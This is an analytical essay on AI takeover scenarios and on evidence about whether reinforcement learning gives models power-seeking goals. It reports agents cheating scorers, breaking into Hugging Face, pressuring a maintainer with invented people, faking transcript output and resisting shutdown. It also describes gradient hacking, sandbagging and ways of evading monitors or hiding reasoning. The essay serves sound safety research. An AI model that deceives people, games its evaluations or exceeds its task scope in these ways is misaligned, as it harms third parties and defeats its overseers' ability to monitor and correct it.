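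How much this matters depends on how often deception raises the score. Suppose it gains ten points, but only on one task in a thousand. Playing the training game then gains an average of a hundredth of a point per task, but Alex has to look for opportunities on every task. If looking lowers its average score by more than a hundredth of a point, honesty scores better. AI 2027 relies on a similar saving of effort when its model stops asking why it wants spare chips, and the same saving could lead a model to stop asking what its graders want. Cotra thinks it brittle to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a scientist but will miss a strategy that reliably scores higher, and that is certainly a poor bet if opportunities to cheat are common.

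In the lab, Alex's manipulation does limited harm. The danger comes when Magma sets hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to work on research. The copies advance technology too fast for people to follow the details, so people score Alex on crude signs such as rising profits. At some point, the copies stand to gain more by trying to take over than by continuing to cooperate.

Cotra expects a takeover whether or not Alex cares about reward. If it does, it would get more reward by controlling its rewards than by earning them, because training works only if better work earns a higher score, so Magma can't always give the top one. For the case where it doesn't, she compares Alex to an advanced alien species that people control absolutely and whose psychology they keep altering to suit themselves. She thinks such a species would probably get more of whatever it wants without people. Turner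 and Christiano's dispute about reward-seeking therefore matters much less to her conclusion than to a description of Agent-4.

Cotra's argument doesn't fully explain why a model would plan far ahead. Reward in training stops at the end of an episode, so a model that wants a high score on today's task has no obvious reason to prepare a coup for next year. She partly answers this by listing different things that "reward" might come to mean for Alex. For example, Alex has a reason to seize the datacenter and keep defending it if it cares about the score that ultimately remains in Magma's records, but it may never attempt a takeover if it only cares about the score it expects by this evening.

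Cotra allows that Alex could simply want to help people. She thinks this somewhat more likely than a random goal, since a drive to help would raise scores early in training. But a benevolent Alex would still have to deceive its raters to keep scoring well. It would then behave in the lab exactly like an Alex that wanted something else, so training would not favour it. This removes one reason to expect benevolence, but it doesn't show that training would eliminate benevolence from a model that already had it, such as the one in AI 2027, which starts RL as a well-meaning assistant.

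She gives a similar answer to the objection that very ambitious humans mostly don't kill for their ambitions. The copies of Alex, she argues, live under the near-total control of a group that doesn't share their values, and people in that position wouldn't need to be psychopaths to revolt. The comparison is fair only if Alex resents that control or at least wants to escape it, which is part of what she is trying to show.

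Cotra thinks that if Magma caught and punished a failed takeover attempt, the punishment would mostly select for patience, because nobody could punish a successful one. So if researchers find fewer and fewer faults in their models, the training may be working, or the models may have learned what the researchers test for. Researchers can't safely find out which is true by giving a model a real chance to take over.

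Kokotajlo changed several parts of Cotra's setup. OpenBrain keeps training old models instead of starting from scratch, its models think and share memories in neuralese, and AIs do nearly all the grading. Cotra had focused on human feedback because many researchers were optimistic about it, while they already agreed that fully automatic scores were risky. She argued that human feedback would not be a sufficient safeguard, and OpenBrain has mostly given it up.

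### Clymer's U3

In Clymer's story, U3 is a far more powerful successor to the computer-using models of early 2025. Its maker trains it through self-improvement loops, and it quickly automates the company's research while hiding its goals by appearing cooperative. Nobody can understand its internal thoughts. To break human resistance, it uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers and then releases engineered pathogens.

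A self-improvement loop helps explain how U3 became so capable so fast, and perhaps why people can't follow its thinking. It doesn't by itself explain why U3 would try to take control. Cotra's reasoning could explain that, since a model playing the training game would look cooperative until it no longer had to. But a model that really was cooperative would look the same up to that point, so the people in the story can't tell from U3's good behaviour which kind of model it is.

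### Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put their story in the middle of a book of arguments, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). In the story, a company called Galvanic trains a reasoning model, Sable, and sets it to work on a large collection of maths problems. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's technical details. Sable has a long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in vectors of 16,384 numbers. It produces a hundred vectors a second on each of 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, or about 1.15 trillion vectors in total. If each vector counted as one English word, a person thinking 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need over 14,000 years to think that many.

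Sable's drives come from the training that made it good at solving problems. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say it tends to pursue knowledge and skill, probe the boundaries of every problem and never waste a scarce resource. These tendencies resemble the drives that AI 2027 gives Agent-4. But Yudkowsky and Soares insist that Sable doesn't pursue knowledge for the joy of it, as a person might, because it doesn't work much like a person inside.

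Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape, using half a dozen techniques that worked on earlier models. They fail because Sable thinks so much about how to think that it ends up reasoning in different concepts, much as a scientist's concepts differ from folk theory. Thoughts in these new concepts don't trigger the safeguard that should have raised an alarm. The failures in AI 2027 are different, because there training itself loosens the meaning of "honest". Galvanic's training against escape may have worked on the thoughts that Sable had at the time.

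Sable then influences its own training. It knows that Galvanic will update its weights the next day to strengthen the thoughts that led to good answers. So while it solves a problem, it repeats a thought that it wants future versions of itself to have. It holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, because the proof would attract too much attention.

Researchers call this gradient hacking, and it is difficult to do. Many RL methods compare each attempt with the average, strengthening what the model did in better attempts and weakening what it did in worse ones. A thought that Sable repeated in every attempt would be weakened by the failures as much as it was strengthened by the successes. To reinforce it, Sable would have to include it mainly in attempts that were going to succeed. A model that can choose which problems to solve might manage this,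 but it would need a good understanding of its own training and a fair amount of self-control.

After Sable escapes, a pandemic spreads in several waves, and the story ends with human extinction. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI with odd preferences would get more of what it wants by taking over, and that a sufficiently clever AI will notice this. They don't attribute the extinction to cruelty, and they say the difficulty isn't a bad temper that further training could remove. In their fifth chapter, they argue that even small differences between an AI's preferences and what people intended would be enough for it to prefer a world without people.

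Whether an AI's preferences would lead it to take over depends on what they are about. An AI that wants as many proofs as possible can always use more computers and the electricity that people are using. But an AI might also care about how it gets things, as a person may want money but not want to steal it. Such an AI could see that a takeover would give it more proofs and still not want to carry one out. Cotra responds that it would take an extreme kind of rule-following to leave humans fully in control. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to reliably give an AI such a preference.

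Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the story itself. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they write that the arguments in the first part of the book "are what ultimately carry the case". They sketch other openings, including a breakthrough in lifelong learning and a long stall followed by a better algorithm. In another, AI spreads slowly through the economy without any breakthrough, often pursuing ends that nobody quite asked for, and people patch the problems as they appear. Then, on an ordinary day, the AIs together become capable of cutting humanity out of the loop if they try. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nearly all paths lead to the same ending, which would make the ending easier to predict than the path. Sketching several paths to ruin can make that claim vivid, but it doesn't show how many paths end differently.

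AI in Context, the video channel of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, retold the Sable story in a 40-minute video with a model closer to current ones. This Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies, and changes its own weights directly instead of trying to steer Galvanic's updates. The channel wanted to show that a dangerous situation doesn't necessarily need a new kind of AI. In this version, Sable can more easily keep its goals from changing if it can access its own weights, but Galvanic also has a better chance of noticing because people can read Sable's reasoning.

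### An AI that marks its own work

*A continual learning misalignment story* (2026) describes an AI whose official training method is to change its own weights. Its author wrote it in a day, in the style of AI 2027, to explore how AIs that keep learning on the job might become misaligned, and says it isn't meant as an accurate forecast. The capability figures come from the AI Futures Project's model, with adjusted settings.

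The AIs of May 2026 have drives to be helpful, match the tone of a conversation, finish hard tasks and avoid doing things that people wouldn't like. In January 2027, researchers at the leading company start work on "self-directed" learning. A model attempts a task, scores the parts of its own reasoning, and changes its weights to improve the steps that seemed most important. The researchers think this may be safer than ordinary training because they can read the model's reasons for its scores.

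Early experiments go slightly wrong. One model proves a conjecture and then moves on to harder ones instead of writing up the proof as instructed. Another allocates computing power correctly but then tries to get more for itself, including by shutting down other people's jobs. The researchers remain confident that more training will remove this behaviour, and by January 2028 the method works well enough for narrow use inside the company.

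By then the judge writes far more than people can read, so other AIs check it and humans sample the results. Its scores don't always match its stated reasons, which the researchers put down to a slightly different taste in research. A year later, self-directed learning takes about half of the computing power used for training, and the AIs practise judging as a skill. They get better at giving scores that strengthen what they find useful without alarming anybody. A drive "not to behave badly" gradually turns into a drive to avoid anything that would make the humans immediately unhappy.

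In this story, the model's current drives influence the scores, which in turn strengthen those drives. Suppose a model slightly overrates steps that gain it computing power, and each update makes both its drive for computing power and the overrating 1% stronger. After 200 updates, the drive is about seven times as strong (1.01²⁰⁰ ≈ 7.3). If a separate judge with fixed standards made the same initial mistake, the mistake could still do damage, but it wouldn't grow with the drive.

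However, this growth requires the judge's errors to lean in one direction, because random errors would change the drives without making them more dangerous on average. By January 2029 in the story, the AIs want more influence over their own internals, but the story doesn't explain how they acquired this wish. One possible explanation is that a drive tends to survive if it biases the scores in its own favour, as a wish to control one's own training would.

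An older AI could serve as a fixed judge, and the author thinks earlier monitors probably would have reported what later ones let pass. But by July 2029, only copies of the AIs doing the research can understand it. These copies are biased towards helping copies of themselves, so the company has to choose between a judge it can trust and one that understands the research.

The ending is much quieter than the others. In 2030 the AIs persuade the company to release them widely, having first built safeguards that stop all misuse. They make themselves useful to politicians, curing one's dog and helping another save a marriage, until governments depend on them. Rival AI companies close, and people hand over control of factories and weapons because humans are too slow and make too many errors. The story stops before the AIs have killed anybody. By then they want to preserve themselves and be praised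 by humans, so the loss of control in this story doesn't depend on the AIs being indifferent to people.

### Five stories and a shared reading list

| Story | What the company trains | Source of the unwanted goals | Support for that step | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2022) | Alex, on varied tasks with human and other scores | Deceiving raters sometimes scores higher, and most goals later favour taking control | An argument under three stated assumptions | Copies of Alex seize control and may kill people who resist |
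| Clymer (2025) | U3, through self-improvement loops | U3 develops them secretly behind a cooperative front | A story that Clymer does not offer as a prediction | U3 confines the few survivors |
| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | Agent-4, on long tasks that AIs mostly score | Training bends the model's good character and turns useful habits into aims | A separate forecast with odds for rival outcomes | The AIs kill humanity |
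| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Sable, which works on hard maths problems | Training for effectiveness leaves strange drives, which Sable then protects | The arguments in the first part of the book | Humanity dies |
| *A continual learning misalignment story* (2026) | AIs that score and change themselves | Drives influence the scores, and the scores strengthen the drives | A one-day sketch that disclaims accuracy | People hand control to the AIs |

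These differences affect what a company could do about the problem. A trustworthy outside judge would break the loop in the 2026 story but would help less with Alex, which looks for whatever the judge still gets wrong. Readable reasoning would make Sable's plans easier to catch, but it doesn't save the company in the 2026 story, where the AIs learn to hide their meaning in plain text.

The five stories may not amount to five independent pieces of evidence, because several links between them are on record. Kokotajlo took the training game and much of his setup from Cotra. The continual learning story was written to imitate AI 2027. Cotra names Paul Christiano as the biggest influence on her views about alignment, says that Carl Shulman introduced her to many of the key arguments, and credits Yudkowsky's older writings, so the stories of Sable and Alex share a source. She also thanks Buck Shlegeris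 of Redwood Research, where Clymer works, although that doesn't show that Clymer took anything from her.

An argument that several writers drew from the same reading may still be right, but readers should count it only once. This matters most for the claim that an AI with almost any unwanted goal would gain by taking control. Cotra, *AI 2027* and the Sable story all rely on some version of that claim, and Yudkowsky and Christiano's circle had been discussing it longer than any other step in the argument. The accounts of how training produces the goals vary more, and the self-scoring loop adds something new.

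Some of the agreement comes from research that anyone following the field could have read about. *AI 2027* and the Sable story both have models that reason in vectors, an idea Yudkowsky and Soares trace to discoveries of late 2024. Any collection of takeover stories will agree that the AI takes over, because a writer who expects training to produce an obedient assistant has no reason to write one.

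## What experiments and incidents say about the goals step

The behaviour of trained models is better evidence about how training shapes goals than the agreement among the takeover stories. By October 2026 there was a good deal of this evidence, including two incidents in which AI agents under test attacked real organizations or people. It supports the beginning of the goals step much better than the end.

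The stories run together three claims about RL, and a finding can support one of them without touching the others:

1. Cheating: RL teaches models to get high scores in ways their developers didn't want.
2. Spread: models trained this way also misbehave outside the tasks that taught them to.
3. Power: models come to want resources, influence or survival for their own sake, and seek them even when no task calls for it.

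In AI 2027, the account of Agent-3 requires only the cheating and spread steps, while the account of Agent-4 also requires the goals step. An agent could easily have the first two without the third. For example, it might break into a computer to finish a job and then make no further use of it.

*Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, summarizes a review of the evidence that fits this division fairly well. The review found strong evidence for specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its objective but not its intent. There was growing evidence for goal misgeneralization, in which a model pursues a wrong goal in new situations, as the maze network did when it ran past the cheese. The review found no clear case of full, intentional power-seeking. *Institutional AI* suggests that current systems probably aren't sophisticated enough yet. That may be right, but people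 who reject the theory would also expect no clear cases, so their absence isn't evidence for the theory.

### Cheating for a score

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) now checks whether the models it tests cheat, which it defines as acting outside the scope of the task. Every model it has checked has tried to. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The evidence is broad, but it doesn't distinguish a model that cheats once in a hundred runs from one that cheats every time. It also doesn't show where the cheating comes from. Models may have learned it from text about hackers and exam cheats during pretraining, so only a comparison of the same model before and after RL would show how much RL adds.

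A much bigger case occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Alex story, together with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

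OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, the agent must break into a piece of test software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Perhaps 30–40% of the tasks are accidentally impossible, because the specified flaw can't be used to break in. Agents given these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and by July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack that followed were copies of an internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its safeguards against hacking switched off.

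Within hours, the agents could work out the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days trying to fool that check. OpenAI was running no such check, and METR believes the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they had. Their efforts led to the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part and got deep into the company's systems, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs. METR judged that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, not to steal answers.

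This is hard to explain except as effort directed at a score. The instructions made clear that only the specified flaw counted, and many agents were already confident that they could not do the task that way. Evaluations, unlike training, also normally leave the model's weights unchanged, so no reinforcement was available. Kokotajlo's goals forecast allows for this. In one version of his reward hypothesis, the AI doesn't seek reinforcement itself but does whatever would have been reinforced if training were still going on.

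METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it does not establish that RL was the cause. However, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. One researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they so readily took assignments from strangers. RL is the obvious candidate because it is the stage of training that rewards agents for passing a scorer.

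### From the test to the outside world

Hugging Face was not part of any agent's task. According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the cheating research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time took part.

The misbehaviour had spread far, from gaming a scorer to breaking into a company. But the agents were still doing a hard technical task with an automatic scorer, which is the kind of situation RL had prepared them for. The AI 2027 scenario requires misbehaviour to spread further. Its Agent-3 also slightly distorts the truth in ordinary research for OpenBrain, where there may be no test to pass. The July incident doesn't show whether the agents involved in it would do the same.

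Some of the agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but would give the others information about the scorer. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, and in at least one case argued that the volunteer had nothing to lose because it had already spoiled its own chance of a pass. Even then, an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer, so a desire for reward alone doesn't explain everything the agents did. They seem to have had either some loyalty to other copies or a habit of obeying whoever gave them instructions, and it would be hard to tell which from a transcript.

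The second incident came to light at the end of the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of seven models on simulated computer networks. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who recognized the deception and refused. AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

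Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and the other two came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of Sol's 35, and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These rates are unreliable estimates of how often the models would do this, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used.

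According to AISI, the agent misbehaved because it was trying to complete its task. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But in some other runs it misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. It is less clear whether the agent disobeyed instructions. According to OpenAI, the prompt specified which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. But AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it acknowledges that it never told them not to deceive people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

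AISI also can't say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. It may have thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise. In that case, its lies would be weak evidence of how it would treat someone it believed was real, and the failure would be more one of judgement than of goals. That would still be alarming in a system with internet access, but the takeover scenarios depend on an AI that knows what it is doing.

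### A newer model that is better on average

Developers can try to train such behaviour away. Cotra expected this to remove the faults that people can see and test for, but not the rest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, provides some evidence of how well this training is working.

OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. The security company Socket relays some of the numbers in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Across 54,218 simulated tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or about one per 1,600 tasks, while Sol received 73. However, Astra looked for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

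AISI found the opposite in a narrower, simulated test, in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by corrupting software that the target relies on.

Both results can be true, because the first covers a wide range of work, most of it presumably routine, while the second puts the model in a situation where an attack is tempting and feasible. Better behaviour on average also doesn't guarantee less harm. If training makes misbehaviour half as common while the model becomes several times better at carrying it out, the number of successful attacks goes up.

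Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also clarified which evaluations it had built after training. A model can pass a test because the test resembles something it was trained on, or because it recognizes that it is being tested. In either case, passing is weak evidence of what the model would do with a real opportunity.

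Sceptics of the takeover stories put more weight on the improvement. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, found no case of lethal misalignment in the record of 2023–2025. He says standard techniques have cut the rate of catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude year after year. He also counts sycophancy as evidence against convergent goals, arguing that a model that flatters its users defers to people too much rather than pursuing resources as the stories predict.

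He wrote in November 2025, before these incidents, but his main observation still holds because neither incident killed anybody. The argument from sycophancy is weaker. A model trained on people's ratings scores well by pleasing them, so the cheating claim predicts flattery. AI 2027 also lists flattering people among the habits that training may turn into goals. Deference doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Many of the July agents joined the attack after other agents had posted requests and assignments, which they may have treated as instructions.

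### Does RL make a model more power-seeking?

Neither incident shows what RL contributed, because nobody compared the same models before and after it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) makes that comparison for OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers have published copies saved at many points in training. The paper studies RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for instance by running code the model wrote.

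Alparslan and colleagues gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval benchmark. The prompts cover six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, copying oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to be aligned. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of at least 0.5 as power-seeking.

| Point in training | Answers flagged, out of 76 | Share |
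|---|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers, before RL | 29 | 38.2% |
| RL, step 50 | 29 | 38.2% |
| RL, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| RL, step 600 | 24 | 31.6% |
| RL, step 1,050 | 14 | 18.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as an early rise followed by a long fall. Ten of the sixteen extra answers appeared during the preference training before RL, so most of the rise was not an effect of RL. During RL the count stayed between 26 and 31 up to step 175, jumped to 35 at step 200, and was back at 29 by step 275, so the peak may be noise. The fall is larger and steadier. In a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family, the share of power-seeking answers also fell, from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end. On these figures, both models gave fewer power-seeking answers after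 a full course of RL than before.

The judging gives reason to doubt that power-seeking declined. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers from the smaller OLMo. GPT-4o had flagged 25.0% of the first copy's answers and 11.8% of the final copy's, and Gemini agreed with GPT-4o on 75.0% and 88.2%. For each copy, the two percentages add up to 100%, as they would if Gemini had flagged nothing. The average gap between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's own average score for each copy (0.303 and 0.224), as it would if Gemini had given every answer a zero. If so, Gemini found no power-seeking in either copy and can't confirm a decline, so the result depends on GPT-4o alone.

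The prompts are also a problem. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference, learns that influential sceptics plan to attend, and is asked how it would handle this, including any steps that people might not notice. A model that replies with a covert plan has mostly done what it was asked. Alparslan and colleagues found that loaded wording didn't explain the trend, but a constant bias in the prompts would still make the absolute numbers hard to interpret. They also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens. If later copies of the model reasoned at greater length, as models often do after RL, more of their answers would have been cut off before reaching a plan.

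Even taken at face value, the study doesn't test the mechanism in AI 2027. In that scenario, a model learns to hoard chips because spare chips help it finish its experiments. A model solving a maths problem has nothing to hoard, and Alparslan and colleagues point out that rewarding correct answers gives little direct incentive to acquire resources. The result therefore fits both AI 2027 and its critics' views. It does count against the simpler idea that enough RL of any kind makes a model more power-hungry. To test the mechanism in AI 2027, researchers would have to follow a model through long RL on tasks where extra computing power, money or access raises the score.

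### What agents do when a shortcut is available

Several well-known experiments have put models in situations where they could resist being shut down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) discusses work by three research groups, including Anthropic, which ran a blackmail experiment, and Palisade, whose researchers suggested that RL on mathematics and coding may be partly responsible for models resisting shutdown. None of the groups claims that today's models have any stake in their own existence. The paper concludes that what looks like self-preservation can be a side effect of pursuing an ordinary goal.

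Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) are more critical of this line of work in *Instrumental Choices*. They note that models sabotaged their own shutdown at high rates in a simple test with maths tasks, but that later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. A model halfway through a list of problems may not realize that a shutdown notice takes priority over finishing it.

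Their own benchmark is meant to remove that ambiguity. It consists of seven office-like tasks on a computer, each with an official procedure and a forbidden shortcut. In one, the agent has to finish some analyses before a virtual machine is switched off, and it can either ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. In another, it can cover a budget shortfall by moving credits from a different team without approval. Each task has eight versions that vary one thing at a time, such as whether anybody is watching, how much is at stake, whether the shortcut is allowed, and whether the official procedure works. They ran each of ten models three times on every version, for 1,680 runs.

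The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, about 17% of their runs, while the other eight models averaged 2.2%. Blocking the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would get the task done, had by far the biggest effect. It raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the ordinary version, or 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect.

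That pattern fits an agent that wants to finish its task. An agent that wanted computing power or survival for its own sake would have just as much reason to take them when the official procedure was working. Some of the remaining cases might come from Turner's intrinsic power-seeking, in which a model keeps a little extra just in case, or from carelessness. The rates are too low and too uneven across models to tell which.

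This benchmark, the July attack and some of AISI's runs all involved impossible or blocked tasks. AISI is adding checks to make sure that its own tasks can be solved, which may be enough in a test. Giving agents only solvable tasks would be much harder in the work the takeover stories are about, because nobody knows in advance which research problems have a solution. Agent-4 would run into dead ends constantly, and OpenBrain's graders would have to reward it for admitting when it was stuck.

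### Did the July agents want power?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did acquire a kind of power. They got hold of passwords, administrator rights and other people's computers, and they ran their own organization with coordinators and assignments. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one we get. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, which reposted the piece, suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped it do so.

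The details in METR's report mostly suggest that the agents were trying to score well on their task, not to gain access for its own sake. The most prominent coordinator on the message board, an agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] ("[big]" is a redaction), hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it was supposed to break into. When the agents it sent found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, whereas an agent that valued access for its own sake would have held on to it. However, its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget. At least 20% of the agents expressed an interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contain some faked output, all of it in small tests. But where the agents gave a reason, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. They showed no interest in altering the record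 of their reasoning, where they discussed all of this openly.

The July agents were quite unlike Agent-4, which knows that its developers are its opponents and hides from them. In AI 2027's terms, they were misaligned but not adversarially misaligned. Similarly, AISI reports that none of its agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems, although some were willing to deceive strangers.

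Some caution is in order because METR, unable to read all those transcripts, left most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. Sol sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious. The investigators found no deliberate deception but say they couldn't rule it out.

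A bigger difficulty is that the same observations would be weaker evidence about a more capable model. The July agents wrote down what they were doing, so their reasoning is decent evidence of their aims. A model that understood its position as well as Agent-4 does would take no forbidden shortcuts in a benchmark and leave no such notes. Low rates of power-seeking are therefore reassuring about models too naive to hide it, but they become less reassuring as models get better at recognizing tests, unless researchers find a way to check goals other than by watching behaviour.

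The power claim may also overstate what takeover requires. About 700 agents broke into a company because it might help them pass a test, with no sign of any further aim. Cotra argued that an AI with almost any aim could gain by taking control, and here an aim as mundane as passing a test was enough to lead to a serious attack. But the agents lacked a reason to keep going. A large share of them stopped running at about the same time early on July 12, probably because something outside had shut them down. The attack faded, and some of the remaining agents noticed that their access was gone and decided to wait. Lasting control would require an aim that continues after the task is over, and no experiment or incident so far shows RL producing one.

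## Why the people in the story fail to stop the AI

An AI with a lasting aim of its own still runs on its developer's computers, so the developer can switch it off. A takeover therefore requires either that nobody notices what the AI is doing or that the people in charge let it keep running after somebody does. *AI 2027* combines the two. OpenBrain's researchers find reasons to distrust Agent-4 but no proof, and a committee then votes on whether to keep using it.

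### Reasoning that nobody can read

The lack of proof is largely due to neuralese, the reasoning in vectors that OpenBrain adopts in March 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare today's models to a person with no short-term memory who has to keep writing notes. A language model works through its layers in order each time it produces a word, and it can pass results from a late layer back to an early one only as written text. If each layer did one step of reasoning, a 100-layer model would have to write something down at least nine times to solve a 1,000-step problem.

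When a model reasons in text, each token carries less than a thousandth of the information that one of its internal vectors can. But this limit helps anyone supervising the model, because long reasoning has to pass through text that people can read. Once OpenBrain feeds the vectors straight back into the model's early layers, its researchers have to try to interpret them or ask the model to summarize its own thoughts. The models' long-term memory also comes to be stored as vectors.

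Neuralese also slows training. A network learning from an existing sentence can practise predicting all the words at once, because the text before each word is already there. With neuralese, the input at each word includes a vector that doesn't exist until the network has processed the previous word, so it must process the words one at a time. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect this slowdown to matter less by April 2027, partly because the later stages of training will make up more of the total.

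AI 2027 suggests that if neuralese doesn't arrive, something else could have the same effect. Models might think in a compressed artificial language, or developers might train written reasoning to look nice and so teach models to hide things in it. But AI 2027 also says the story would be more hopeful if the first AIs to automate research still thought in faithful English, meaning text that reflects how a model really reaches its answers. This is easier to check in advance than most other turning points in the scenario.

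### How readable real models are

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still writes out a chain of thought, but readers learn less from it than they did from earlier models' reasoning. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, meaning how far a model's written reasoning reveals its misbehaviour, in the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

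OpenAI tested Astra both with and without giving it a reason to hide. Monitorability also fell on the company's standard tests, according to system card passages quoted in a LessWrong essay, *Astra is hard to monitor*. The finding that Astra could evade the monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to try, so it doesn't show that Astra is inclined to do so. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

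A model can do a short task without writing anything down, but it would probably have to write down some of a long plan to deceive its developer. How much reasoning it can do between two words depends on its architecture. Astra uses looped Transformers, which send their vectors through the same layers several times before writing the next word. A 50-layer network that loops four times can do 200 layers' worth of work without writing any of it down.

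Looping is a limited step towards neuralese. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Their concern did not depend on looping making Astra itself harder to monitor. Kokotajlo made the same point to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard. A promise from OpenAI alone would not be enough, because a company that accepts worse performance to keep its models readable can fall behind one that doesn't.

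These facts fit the direction of AI 2027 and come some months before its date for neuralese. They fit less well with its account of OpenBrain, where nobody weighs the loss of a readable record. Pachocki and colleagues had co-written a 2025 paper that called readable reasoning valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes, and OpenAI measured the decline and published it before releasing the model anyway. The written record is still very useful for now, since METR's investigators learned what the July agents were trying to achieve mainly by having the agents' reasoning read.

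### The warning signs

In AI 2027, OpenBrain uses its older models to watch its newer ones. Agent-3 reads every line of code that Agent-4 writes, but it understands Agent-4's neuralese no better than people understand Agent-3's. Checking thoughts also takes a lot of compute. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues suppose that OpenBrain spends 1% of its compute on monitoring and that the monitor uses a tenth as much compute per step as Agent-4, which would let it check one in ten of Agent-4's steps.

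The researchers have several reasons to suspect Agent-4. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some alignment research. Noise normally makes a network worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes that detect certain topics inside the network also pick up deception and takeover while Agent-4 is doing unrelated work. The team has also deliberately built misaligned models and found that its usual training neither removes the misalignment nor reveals it.

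Each finding could have an innocent explanation. The probes raise false alarms, and with 300,000 copies running, one false alarm per thousand copies per day would mean 300 a day. The deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's tests would miss a schemer, but they don't show that Agent-4 is one.

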